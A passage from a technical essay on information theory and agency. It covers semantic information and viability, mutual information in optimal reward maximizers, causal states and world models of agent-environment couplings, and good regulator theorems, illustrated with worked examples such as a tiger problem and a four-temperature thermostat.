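Other models show similar thresholds. *The Physics of Life*, a review by Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), describes one in networks of coupled oscillators, where the threshold depends on how the network is connected. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) models a planet whose daisies help regulate its conditions. Viability is high and level when the daisies are strongly correlated with their environment, and drops steeply when the correlation is weak. The study does not claim a strict semantic threshold, because it did not carry out the full set of scrambling interventions. This caution is justified, because a flourishing biosphere might produce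 strong correlations without depending on them, and only scrambling can show whether it depends on them.

*Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) describes Maurizio Magarini's results on bacteria that navigate by chemical gradients. The bacteria could survive as well as possible without maximizing their mutual information with the environment, and their viability was more closely related to transfer entropy. This fits the ant's case, where half of the mutual information was about the weather.

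Some applications replace survival with another measure. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* discusses artificial cells that respond to a chemical signal by making a toxin against cancer cells. These cells are not alive, so the measure is whether they complete their task. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses channel capacity, the most mutual information a channel can carry, as its viability function. That may suit a communication system, but it measures the usefulness of information by an amount of information, so it does not show whether the information is useful for anything else.

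### Choices behind the result

One objection to these applications is that semantic information reflects the researcher's choices as much as the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the boundary between system and environment, the initial probabilities, the timescale, the viability function and the scrambling method.

Whether there is any semantic information can depend on the timescale. In the model with five locations, information about the food affects survival only at intermediate timescales. No agent can have starved after three steps, and almost every agent has starved after ten, because there was only one unit of food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that the timescale should suit the system. For people, they suggest something between 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. They also propose choosing the timescale, the boundary and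 the initial probabilities that give the largest measure of semantic information, which might allow a program to find agents automatically. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but they leave open which measure to maximise.

The viability function is harder to choose. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms produce a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in one of those arrangements. But a system with low entropy isn't necessarily alive, since an ant frozen solid can have low entropy too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider using the probability that the system is in a set of viable states, but specifying that set for a real organism is extremely difficult.

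Some results depend on this choice more than others. In the five-location model, the value of information is 22.1 bits of entropy, but it would be higher if the dead state were assumed to have an internal entropy of more than 100 bits. The amount of semantic information, 1.37 bits, depends only on which scramblings cause a loss, not on the size of the loss.

Papers differ on whether the system or the scientist determines viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that the scientist does. They distinguish viability from the goals that economists assign to agents, because it applies to any physical system and because an agent must exist to achieve almost any other goal. They add that researchers might eventually derive it from the system's dynamics. Sowinski and colleagues, and Bartlett and colleagues, describe viability as already intrinsic to the system. Kolchinsky co-wrote all three papers.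 Both descriptions are partly right, because the dynamics determine how long a forager lives, but a researcher chose to measure its lifetime. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that for some organisms the relevant quantity could be the change in a resource such as carbon or phosphorus. An organism's semantic information about phosphorus could differ from its semantic information about staying alive.

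The forager's information threshold also depends on the family of scramblings used. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method would divide all directions into sectors and send the forager in a random direction within the correct sector. The error could be as large as the sector's width, so the sectors could be no wider than 14.5 degrees. That takes 25 equal sectors, or 4.64 bits. With the noise that Sowinski and colleagues used, the threshold is 3.64 bits, one bit lower, although the forager and its needs are the same. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim that there is a single best way to scramble. Coarse-graining has an advantage for finding a partition because it produces cells, whereas noise blurs all directions equally.

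Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, questions whether meaning has to serve survival. He argues that the Buddha's teachings changed world history, but the Buddha might have lived just as long without them. Bartlett therefore drops viability and instead scrambles some of the information in a system, compares the probabilities of its later states with and without the scrambling, and divides the difference by the number of bits scrambled. This avoids choosing a viability function but still requires choosing a timescale and what to scramble. It also brings back the original problem, because a measure that includes every effect cannot pick out the ones that matter to the agent. If the ant is still wet in the evening, scrambling the weather changes the probabilities of the later states, so the weather counts again.

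### Reward in place of survival

Besides survival, growth and reward can also serve as standards of success. Bartlett and colleagues discuss populations whose growth multiplies across generations in a changing environment. If these populations can respond to a cue, the mutual information between the cue and the environment determines how much their maximum growth rate can rise. Researchers who study artificial agents usually measure success by reward, a number the agent receives for each state it visits.

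Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment if the agent collects as much reward as possible. Their question comes from a debate in AI about whether a successful system must contain a model of the world. They titled the paper *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* in February and renamed it *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* when they revised it in July.

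The environment has n states, and the agent can see which one it is in. In each state it chooses one of m actions, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. An observer knows the reward for each state but not the transition probabilities, and treats all possible sets of them as equally likely. How much does the observer learn from being told which policy is best?

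The answer is exactly n log₂ m bits for every reward function except one that gives all states the same reward.

A forager moves between a meadow, which has food, and a wood, which has none. From either place it can take path A or path B. Four numbers describe a possible world, the probabilities that each path from each place leads to the meadow. With only two places, being in the meadow is always better, so the best policy is to take the path more likely to lead there. If the probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B from the meadow, and 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B from the wood, the best policy is A in the meadow and B in the wood. An observer who learns this policy knows which path is better in each place, which is 2 bits, but does not learn any of the four probabilities.

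The general proof has three parts.

1. Each policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state turns every world where one policy is best into a world where another is best. The swap pairs the worlds one to one and preserves volume, so the two shares are equal. A series of such swaps connects any two policies.
2. Ties have no effect on the result. The difference in reward between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct a world in which the two policies do differ, which rules out the first possibility.
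3. The best policies therefore divide the space of possible worlds into mⁿ cells of equal volume. Learning which cell contains the actual world gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

The result holds whether the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, a total in which later rewards count for less, or a total over a fixed number of steps. If the number of steps is fixed, there must be at least two, or the agent must have some chance of starting in each state.

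This partition sorts possible worlds, each with its own transition probabilities, whereas the ant's sorts the states of one world. It is also very coarse. With ten states and four actions, the best policy carries 20 bits, while describing the world takes 360 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires, and they make no claim about how an agent would store it. The observer gains the information by knowing that the policy is optimal. An agent that found the same policy by luck would behave identically without having learned anything about its world.

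The theorem covers only optimal policies that use no randomness or memory, in worlds where the agent sees the complete state. Harwood and colleagues leave less capable agents for future work.

The theorem also depends on the assumption that the observer initially treats all transition probabilities as equally likely and independent of one another, and so learns nothing about one state from what happens in another. Suppose the forager's two places can each be wet or dry, which makes four states, and the weather changes on its own without affecting where the paths lead. For four states and two actions, the theorem gives 4 bits. But an observer who knows that the weather is irrelevant expects the best policy to be the same in both kinds of weather. Only four of the 16 policies can then be best, and learning which one it is gives 2 bits. Harwood and colleagues extend their theorem to other initial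 beliefs, provided that relabelling the actions leaves those beliefs unchanged. This observer's beliefs do not meet that condition, because swapping the two paths only in wet weather would make the weather matter.

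## A controller that meets only part of what its environment can do

The forager choosing between two paths could see which place it was in, but many agents receive only readings that depend on a hidden state. They have to predict from their history, the sequence of everything they have sensed and done so far. One can sort histories in the same way as states of the environment, by putting two together when the difference between them doesn't affect what follows.

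### Causal states

Suppose a process produces one symbol at each step. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same class if

p(future | h) = p(future | h′)

for every possible future. These classes are the causal states of the process. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the idea dates from 1989, when researchers studying chaotic systems combined a way of grouping histories by their forecasts with the theory of automata.

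A fair coin has one causal state, since no record of past tosses helps to predict the next. A night watchman who never has two nights off in a row, and who tosses a coin after each night at work to decide whether he works the next, has two. One contains all the histories that end with a night at work, and the other all those that end with a night off. He works two nights in three, so the causal state has an entropy of 0.918 bits. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) analyses this process in abstract form and gives the information shared by its past and future as only about 0.25 bits. Predicting the watchman as well as possible therefore takes more memory than the information the past gives about the future.

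A causal state can also depend on events far back in the history. Suppose a bell-ringer always rings an even number of strokes between pauses. After an even number of strokes, another stroke and a pause are equally likely, and after an odd number, another stroke is certain. There are again two causal states, but no fixed number of recent steps is always enough to tell which one applies, because the current run of strokes may have started before those steps.

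Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that predicts as well as the complete history. If another grouping put two histories with different forecasts into one class, its forecast for that class would average the two, which adds uncertainty. Any grouping that predicts equally well must therefore refine the causal states. The current causal state and the next symbol also determine the next causal state, because two histories with the same forecast for every future still have the same forecast after the same symbol is added to both.

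Sorting histories can give a very different result from sorting states of the world. In the coin-flipping world, the intrinsic partition had three cells, because one state always gave a reading of 0 and another always gave 1. But if all five states are equally likely at the start, every history of readings is followed by fair coin flips, so all the histories form a single causal state.

These states are called "causal", but *Causal blankets* (2020) cautions that they are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened under different conditions only if the system is fully observed. In other cases, they are just the best available predictors.

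Barnett and Crutchfield extended causal states to systems that receive inputs. Two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. Because the definition covers every sequence, the causal states don't depend on where the inputs come from. But the amount of information the system stores does depend on its inputs. One of their examples is a device that outputs 1 only if its present and previous inputs are both 0. It has two causal states, one for each possible previous input. If a fair coin supplies the inputs, the causal state carries 1 bit. If every input is 1, the device stays in one state, and the causal state carries no information.

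### Three ways to sort the same histories

An agent and its environment supply each other's inputs. The agent's actions are inputs to the environment, and the environment's observations are inputs to the agent. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, therefore sort the same histories of actions and observations in three ways. Two histories belong to the same

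- environment class if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions;
- agent class if they give the same probabilities for future actions under every sequence of future observations;
- joint class if they give the same probabilities for the future actions and observations that the coupled pair will produce.

The example has a hidden bit and two actions. Resetting replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and holding leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit, which is wrong with probability η. The controller's fixed rule is to reset the bit and then hold it once. If the reading after this hold is 1, the controller holds once more before resetting, and if the reading is 0, it resets immediately.

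When η = 0.1, a reading of 1 is nine times as likely if the bit is 1 as if it is 0. Each reading of 1 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. The odds are even just after a reset. If d is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s in the readings since then, including the one that follows the reset, the odds are 9ᵈ to 1, regardless of the order of the readings.

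Four histories, each with a reset and one hold, show how the three groupings differ.

| Readings after reset and hold | Surplus | Probability that the bit is 1 | Controller's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.988 | Hold |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Reset |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Hold |
| 0, 0 | −2 | 0.012 | Reset |

The environment classes depend only on the surplus, so the two middle rows share a class. The agent classes depend only on what the controller will do, so the first row shares a class with the third, and the second with the fourth. The first and third rows are in different joint classes because the coming hold will probably give a different reading in each case. The second and fourth share a joint class because the coming reset erases the difference between them. In these four cases the joint partition refines the agent partition, but neither refines the environment partition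 or is refined by it.

### Infinitely many classes, and five

If holding can continue forever, the surplus can reach any whole number. Each value gives a different probability p that the bit is 1, and the probability of reading 1 after another hold is 0.1 + 0.8p, which increases with p. Each value of the surplus therefore has its own environment class, so there are infinitely many classes.

Most of these classes differ very little. At a surplus of 3, the bit is 0 with probability 1/730. Treating a larger surplus as 3 therefore changes the probability of any later event by less than 0.0014, whatever fixed plan of action follows. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) points out that an agent needs fewer memory states if it may merge histories with similar futures and accept some error. But the class formed by merging all surpluses of 3 or more is not closed under the dynamics.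 After a hold and a reading of 0, a surplus of 3 falls to 2 and leaves the class, while a surplus of 4 falls to 3 and stays.

The coupled pair needs no such approximation, because the controller holds at most twice after a reset. The surplus is 1 or −1 after the reset. The first hold changes it to 2, 0 or −2, and the controller holds again only if the reading was 1, in which case the surplus is 2 or 0. The second hold changes it to 3, 1 or −1. The surplus therefore stays between −2 and 3.

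Baltieri and colleagues find five joint classes. With η = 0.1, they are as follows.

| Next action | Surplus | Probability that the next reading is 1 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | 0.5 | 40% |
| First hold | 1 | 0.82 | 20% |
| First hold | −1 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Second hold | 2 | 0.89 | 16.4% |
| Second hold | 0 | 0.5 | 3.6% |

The agent has three classes, one for each stage of its routine. Given the shares in the table, the entropy is 1.52 bits for the stage and 2.06 bits for the joint class. The extra 0.54 bits concern what the readings have revealed about the hidden bit, to the extent that this still affects the next reading.

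In this example, the joint classes can be built by combining the environment and agent classes. Nine combinations of surplus and stage occur, and merging the five that come just before a reset into one leaves the five joint classes. Baltieri and colleagues prove that this construction works if the pair of classes is sufficient to predict the coupled process and a few technical conditions hold. There are then at most as many joint classes as combinations that occur. But classes worked out separately for the agent and the environment may not be sufficient, because they can leave out correlations between the two or information about timing.

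### Keeping only what the coupling supports

There are infinitely many environment classes because they depend on what would happen during runs of holds that this controller never performs. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model that covers only actions with positive probability in the coupled process.

After a history h, the coupling supports action a if p(a | h) is greater than zero. For a supported action, the restricted model gives the usual probabilities of observations,

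p(o | a, h) = p(a, o | h) / p(a | h).

For an unsupported action, the restricted model outputs a special failure symbol, and from then on it outputs only that symbol, whatever actions follow. All histories that contain a failure therefore form one additional class, the sink. Two histories without a failure are in the same class if the restricted model gives the same outputs after both, including the same failures.

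Dividing by the action's probability removes the effect of how often the agent takes that action. When the controller is about to hold for the first time with a surplus of 1, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.82 and 0 with probability 0.18. If a different controller held only a quarter of the time at this point, the joint probabilities of holding and then reading 1 or 0 would be 0.205 and 0.045. Dividing them by ¼ would again give 0.82 and 0.18.

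Baltieri and colleagues prove that one can read the restricted classes off the joint ones. Take two histories in the same joint class.

1. They give the same probability for every pair of next action and observation.
2. Adding up over observations gives the same probability for each action, so the coupling supports an action after both histories or after neither.
3. If it supports the action, the division gives the same probabilities of observations. If not, the model gives the failure symbol in both cases.
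4. If the same action and observation then follow both histories, the longer histories are again in one joint class, and the argument repeats.

The two histories therefore belong to the same restricted class. Apart from the sink, the restricted classes cannot outnumber the joint classes. There may be fewer of them, because the joint classes can separate histories that differ only in how likely the agent is to take an action. The joint model also determines the transitions between restricted classes.

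In the example, the restricted environment model has six classes, the five from the table and the sink. The corresponding restricted agent model has four, its original three and a sink. The restriction rules out nothing on the agent's side because every sequence of readings is possible when readings can be wrong.

Treating failure as an outcome lets us sort histories into well-defined classes. Without the failure symbol, we would have to group histories that agree about every action supported after both. A history that supports only a reset shares no action with one that supports only a hold, so it would agree with both kinds of first hold in the table, although these disagree with each other. The relation would therefore not be transitive and would not give well-defined classes. Roboticists met a similar difficulty with actions that lack outcomes.

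But the failure symbol also makes the model describe the agent's behavior as well as the environment. The reading sequences 1, 0 and 0, 1 lead to the same beliefs about the hidden bit, so the unrestricted model puts them in the same class. The restricted model separates them only because the controller resets after one and holds after the other. The restriction therefore splits some environment classes as well as merging others.

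The restricted model also cannot predict what would follow an action the agent never takes. After three readings of 1, the unrestricted model gives a probability of 0.899 that another hold would produce a fourth. The restricted model gives only the failure symbol, so it cannot help an engineer decide whether the controller should hold for longer. Ay and Löhr's policy-dependent distinctions have the same limitation. The failure symbol does at least show when a question goes beyond what the coupling supports.

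The small number of classes also depends on some probabilities being exactly zero. Suppose that after its second hold, the controller had a one-in-a-million chance of holding again at each step before resetting. It would behave just as before nearly all the time, but runs of holds of any length would be possible, so both the joint model and the restricted model would have infinitely many classes.

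### World models in reinforcement learning

Baltieri and colleagues apply these distinctions to world models, the parts of a reinforcement learning system that predict what will happen. Their paper builds on *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), which is about simulated environments for testing AI agents before deployment. That study looked for simpler models of the environment that would suit any agent under test, and found a trade-off between a model's efficiency and how easily people can interpret it.

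The newer paper adds that a compact model learned from an agent's own experience may describe only the coupled process. Such a model may predict the agent's usual course very well but be unreliable for planning a different one. Researchers should therefore ask whether a network's internal state is meant to predict the environment, the agent or the two together before they ask whether it represents beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues suggest using the three kinds of classes as reference points for studying trained networks, including transformers, the type behind most language models. They leave this to future work, so the example shows only that a compact model can arise in this way.

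### Agents with limited memory and time

Baltieri and colleagues consider either one controller or every possible sequence of actions. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, takes an intermediate approach and considers all controllers with at most m memory states that act for at most T steps. Two histories of equal length are equivalent if every controller in this family gives the same probabilities for the remaining readings:

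p(later readings | h, controller) = p(later readings | h′, controller).

Nixon also defines a distance between two histories. For each controller, he finds the smallest average change that would turn one history's distribution of later readings into the other's. The distance is the largest of these values over all controllers. It is zero for equivalent histories, and tolerating distances above zero gives coarser, approximate groupings.

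The name refers to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the 1950s about machines that accept some words and reject others. Two beginnings of a word are equivalent if no ending turns one into an accepted word and the other into a rejected one. If the machine accepts only words with an even number of a's, for example, the beginnings fall into two classes, those with an even number of a's and those with an odd number. The smallest machine that accepts the same words has one state for each class.

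Nixon's main theorem is the counterpart for agents and environments. For any fixed family of controllers, the classes of histories form a smaller model of the environment that gives every controller in the family the same probabilities of readings as the original. No other model built from histories does this with fewer classes, and the smallest model is unique except for the names of its classes. As with causal states, the proof relies on equivalent histories staying equivalent after the same next reading. Any other model that reproduces all the probabilities must then separate at least the histories that these classes separate.

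Adding controllers to the family makes the partition finer or leaves it unchanged, since each new controller may reveal a new difference. Two families can give different partitions even when their controllers have the same number of memory states. Suppose two rooms respond differently only if the controller presses button A and then button B. A controller with one memory state and no clock follows the same rule at every step. If the rule involves no chance, it always presses A or always presses B, and the rooms seem identical. If it picks a button at random each time, it presses A and then B a quarter of the time, which reveals the difference. A controller with a clock can press A at the first step and B at the second.

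Nixon proves that with a clock, random choices never distinguish histories that fixed choices cannot. A random controller's probabilities are a weighted average of the probabilities for controllers that make a fixed choice at each step. If none of those controllers distinguishes two histories, the average does not either.

### Listening for a tiger

One of Nixon's experiments uses Tiger, a standard test problem in planning. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and at each step the agent can open a door or listen. Listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85, so it resembles holding the hidden bit, the tiger's location, with some error. In the standard version, opening a door restarts the game with the tiger placed at random.

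If the agent listens twice and the first sound comes from the left, the second also comes from the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If the first sound comes from the right, the probability that the second comes from the left is 0.255. The difference of 0.49 is the distance between the two histories when the horizon is two steps.

Nixon counted the classes for controllers with one memory state, with and without a clock.

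| Horizon | Histories | Classes without a clock | Classes with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| 6 | 127 | 22 | 64 |
| 8 | 511 | 37 | 256 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 56 | 1,024 |

The counts without a clock follow from the surplus of sounds on one side. The controllers used here make no random choices, so each repeats a single action, and only the one that always listens gains any information. After t sounds, the surplus has t + 1 possible values. With a horizon of four, this gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 classes for histories of zero to three sounds. All histories of four sounds form one more class, because nothing follows them.

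With a clock, every history that stops short of the horizon has its own class. Nixon's histories record readings but not actions, so what a reading means depends on what the controller was doing when it got it. For example, if a controller listened at both steps, the two sounds cancel out, whether the history is "left, right" or "right, left". But if it opened a door at the first step and listened at the second, only the second sound is informative, so the two histories point to different doors. If histories also recorded actions, as they do for Baltieri and colleagues, listening twice and hearing both sides would lead to the same class in either order. Many of the 1,024 classes thus result from leaving actions out of the history.

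Extra memory can have the same effect as a clock. At a horizon of four, controllers with two memory states and no clock also separated 16 classes. In some small grid worlds that Nixon tested, a clock made no difference.

For the family with a clock, Nixon proves that the classes preserve the expected value of any goal that depends only on readings and actions. In Tiger, the best plan according to the classes was always as good as the best plan for the original problem, but finding it was much slower. At a horizon of ten, it took about 1,200 seconds using the classes and about 1.1 seconds directly. Nixon presents the classes mainly as a standard for judging faster approximations, and does not offer a fast exact method. The guarantee does not cover rewards that depend on the hidden state, because histories with different expected rewards can give the same probabilities for every later reading.

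Nixon describes equivalent histories as situations that no bounded observer can distinguish, but a particular bounded agent may also fail to distinguish histories that are not equivalent. A controller with one memory state has the same memory after every history, so its actions cannot depend on its past readings. Only its clock changes, and in the thin sense of perception it perceives nothing. The 56 or 1,024 classes separate histories that lead to different probabilities of readings for at least one controller in the family. Detecting these differences requires comparing the probabilities. The memory limit restricts how the controllers can act on the environment, but it does not limit the memory available for that comparison. Nixon also outlines a coarser grouping for agents that gradually lose the distinctions they have learned, and leaves its development to companion work.

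## A thermostat, a doorstop and the beliefs attributed to them

When a thermostat turns the heating on, people may say that it "thinks" the room is too cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues work out when a device's dynamics allow an observer to describe it this way in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). The partitions in the earlier cases sort environment states by their effect on the agent. Virgo and colleagues instead list the environment states that can accompany each state of the agent, and treat this list as what the agent believes.

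### What Conant and Ashby proved

The "good regulator" in the title refers to the claim in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a system in a varying state S, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that depends on S and R. In one of their examples, a hunter shooting at a pheasant has to allow for the wind and the bird's angle. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z.

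Their theorem states that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. If it shifted towards the response whose outcome is more common overall, the probabilities of the outcomes would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. An optimal regulator therefore mixes responses only when they lead to the same outcome, and it can then use just one of them without loss.

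This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". A function is also a very weak kind of model. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines ground that slopes so that a golf ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle counts as a model of the hole's location, because a constant is a function too. Low entropy shows only that the outcome is steady, so by that measure a heater that kept a room at 50 °C would do as well as one that kept it at 20 °C.

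Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that only repeated its input would count as a model. He describes conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. Suppose a gardener reads the instruments in a greenhouse at noon, but learns only in the evening whether the task is to heat, water or air it. At noon the gardener writes the shortest note that won't make any evening decision worse. If the possible tasks are varied enough, any two different conclusions about the greenhouse will call for different decisions in at least one task. The note must then contain exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives for the greenhouse's state. Many regulators don't meet these conditions, including a thermostat, which always has the same task.

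Virgo and colleagues keep the claim about every good regulator and change what it means to have a model.

### Regulating sets

Virgo and colleagues describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that form a deterministic perception-action loop. In each time step, the agent in state x takes action r(x). The environment then moves from state y to y′ and produces a sensor reading s, given by (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)), and the agent moves to state u(x, s).

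This example uses an invented thermostat in a room whose temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The temperature rises by one when the thermostat is ON, to a maximum of 4, and falls by one when it is OFF, to a minimum of 1. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches OFF if the temperature is 3 or more, and ON otherwise. The table shows the next state of the thermostat and room for each present state.

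| Thermostat | Room at 1 | Room at 2 | Room at 3 | Room at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON | ON, 2 | OFF, 3 | OFF, 4 | OFF, 4 |
| OFF | ON, 1 | ON, 1 | ON, 2 | OFF, 3 |

From any start, thermostat and room settle within two steps into a cycle between (ON, 2) and (OFF, 3).

An observer specifies the goal as a "good set" G of pairs of agent and environment states. Because G contains pairs, the goal can concern the room, as with a thermostat, or the agent itself, as with an animal that must keep its body temperature within limits. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in R stays in R. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

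If every temperature is acceptable, G contains all eight pairs. Each regulating set must include the cycle, because every pair leads to it. It can also include other pairs, as long as it includes everything they lead to. There are 25 such sets. If only temperatures 2 and 3 are acceptable, the cycle is the only regulating set. If only temperature 2 is acceptable, there is no regulating set, and the thermostat is not a good regulator for that goal.

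### From regulating sets to beliefs

Given a regulating set, the belief map assigns to each agent state x the environment states paired with it in R:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

A belief here is a set of possibilities, without probabilities. Four of the 25 regulating sets give these beliefs:

| Pairs in R | Belief when ON | Belief when OFF |
|---|---|---|
| (ON, 2), (OFF, 3) | {2} | {3} |
| (ON, 1), (ON, 2), (OFF, 3), (OFF, 4) | {1, 2} | {3, 4} |
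| (ON, 1), (ON, 2), (OFF, 2), (OFF, 3) | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| All eight | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

To deserve the name, beliefs should change sensibly as new readings arrive. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in B, takes action a and receives reading s can conclude that the new state is in

update(B, a, s) = { y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B }.

The belief map is consistent if

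update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

for every agent state x and every reading s. The new belief may be broader than the evidence requires, so the agent may forget, but it must not rule out anything that the old belief and the reading leave open.

Suppose the thermostat's belief is {1, 2} when it is ON and {3, 4} when it is OFF. When it is ON, the temperature rises to 2 or 3. A reading of 2 shows that the temperature is exactly 2, but the thermostat stays ON and its belief remains {1, 2}, which is true but less precise than the reading. A reading of 3 switches the thermostat OFF, and the new belief {3, 4} is also true. A reading of 4 would contradict the old belief and leave the set of conclusions empty, so the condition would allow any new belief.

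By contrast, the beliefs {1} for ON and {3} for OFF are inconsistent. If the temperature is 1, the heating raises it to 2 and the thermostat stays ON, so the attributed belief would still be that the temperature is 1.

### The theorem

Virgo and colleagues also write φ(x) for the environment states that are acceptable when the agent is in state x. Their theorem matches each part of the definition of a regulating set with a statement about beliefs.

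1. R is forward-closed if and only if the belief map is consistent. Both mean that if y is paired with x, the next environment state is paired with the next agent state.
2. R is non-empty if and only if at least one agent state has a non-empty belief.
3. R lies inside G if and only if ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, which means that the agent always believes its goal is met.

An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and acting in ways that, according to those beliefs, keep its goal satisfied. The model in this interpretation is the environment machine itself, with its states and its responses to each action.

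Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model if its responses are a function of the system's states. Here the map goes in the opposite direction. It assigns each of the agent's states a set of environment states, and these sets change with the evidence. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or as simple as possible, and it doesn't have to observe the whole environment.

The theorem is so general partly because it is close to a translation. Virgo and colleagues describe the two maps as the sets R and G "in disguise". Their definition of regulation is also easy to meet, since the agent only has to succeed from one suitable starting point. A timer that switches at every step would qualify if it started ON in a room at temperature 2. It would follow the same cycle as the thermostat and be assigned the same beliefs, {2} and {3}, despite having no sensor.

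### Beliefs that overlap

Only one of the 25 regulating sets partitions the temperatures, the one with beliefs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. In three others the beliefs do not overlap but leave out at least one temperature. In the remaining 21 they overlap. Overlap is acceptable in a set of beliefs, since a person can consider rain possible both on a cloudy day and on a clear one.

The same thermostat's sensor partition has the cells {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. When the thermostat is ON, the temperature is about to rise, so only a present temperature of 1 keeps it ON. When it is OFF, the temperature is about to fall, so only a present temperature of 4 keeps it OFF. Temperatures 2 and 3 make the thermostat switch in either state.

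The beliefs {2} and {3} separate two temperatures that the sensor partition groups together. The sensor partition groups temperatures by what the thermostat will do next, while the belief map gives the temperatures that occur with its current state, which depend on how it reached that state. On the cycle, the thermostat is ON because its last reading was 2.

### When settled coupling hides the sensor

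On the cycle, with both states equally frequent, the thermostat's next state reveals the present temperature. If the temperature is 2 the thermostat will be OFF, and if it is 3 it will be ON, so the two share 1 bit of information. But the thermostat's present state already reveals the temperature, so

I(M′; E) = 1 bit and I(M′; E | M) = 0.

The settled thermostat therefore shows non-trivial informational closure, like the timer and the copier in the discussion of the snail. A researcher who recorded only the cycle would measure no flow of information from the room to the thermostat, although the thermostat takes a reading at every step.

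The flow appears before the system settles. If all eight combinations are equally likely at the start, the thermostat's next state carries 0.81 bits about the temperature beyond what its present state provides. The figure is 1 bit in the following step and zero from then on, because the system has reached the cycle.

Opening a window would also reveal the sensor. Suppose cold air brings the room from 3 down to 2 while the thermostat is OFF. The room then cools to 1, the thermostat switches ON and stays ON for an extra step, and the cycle between 2 and 3 resumes. The timer would switch back OFF too early and leave the room alternating between 1 and 2 indefinitely.

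### Internal models in control theory

The internal model principle is the engineering version of Conant and Ashby's claim. Roughly, a controller that fully compensates for a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind one family of these results. The controller must bring the system into its target states from any starting state and keep it there. Once the system is in those states, the controller's next state must depend only on its current one.

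The invented thermostat meets these assumptions. The system reaches the cycle from every starting state, and the thermostat switches at every step whether the temperature is 2 or 3. It can run on its own there because its sensor partition puts 2 and 3 in the same cell. If the target also included temperatures 1 and 4 and the system could remain among them, the thermostat would have to react to the room and the assumption would fail. Baltieri and colleagues give noise as a realistic reason for such a failure, since a controller must keep responding to a noisy system to hold it within a margin of error.

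In their definition, one system models another if a function maps each state of the modelled system to a state of the model, reaches every state of the model and respects the dynamics of both. The model's "belief" in a given state is the set of all states mapped to it. Because the function maps each state to only one model state, these beliefs never overlap and always form a partition, unlike most of the thermostat's 25 possibilities. They also change in a fixed way, whatever the agent observes. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every such model of a system without inputs also gives a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs, though a simple one that ignores observations.

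Under the assumptions so far, the controller models the complete system, including itself. The traditional theorem's conclusion, that the controller models only the environment, also requires each environment state to occur with exactly one state of the complete system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify.

Thobani objects that even the traditional version is too permissive. As a bicycle rides over bumpy ground, the length of its suspension spring corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground under the front wheel. With suitable definitions of the states and the target, the spring satisfies the formal criteria for an internal model. According to Thobani, a proper model must make predictions that represent something in the world and that the agent can use to guide its actions.

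### Beliefs with probabilities

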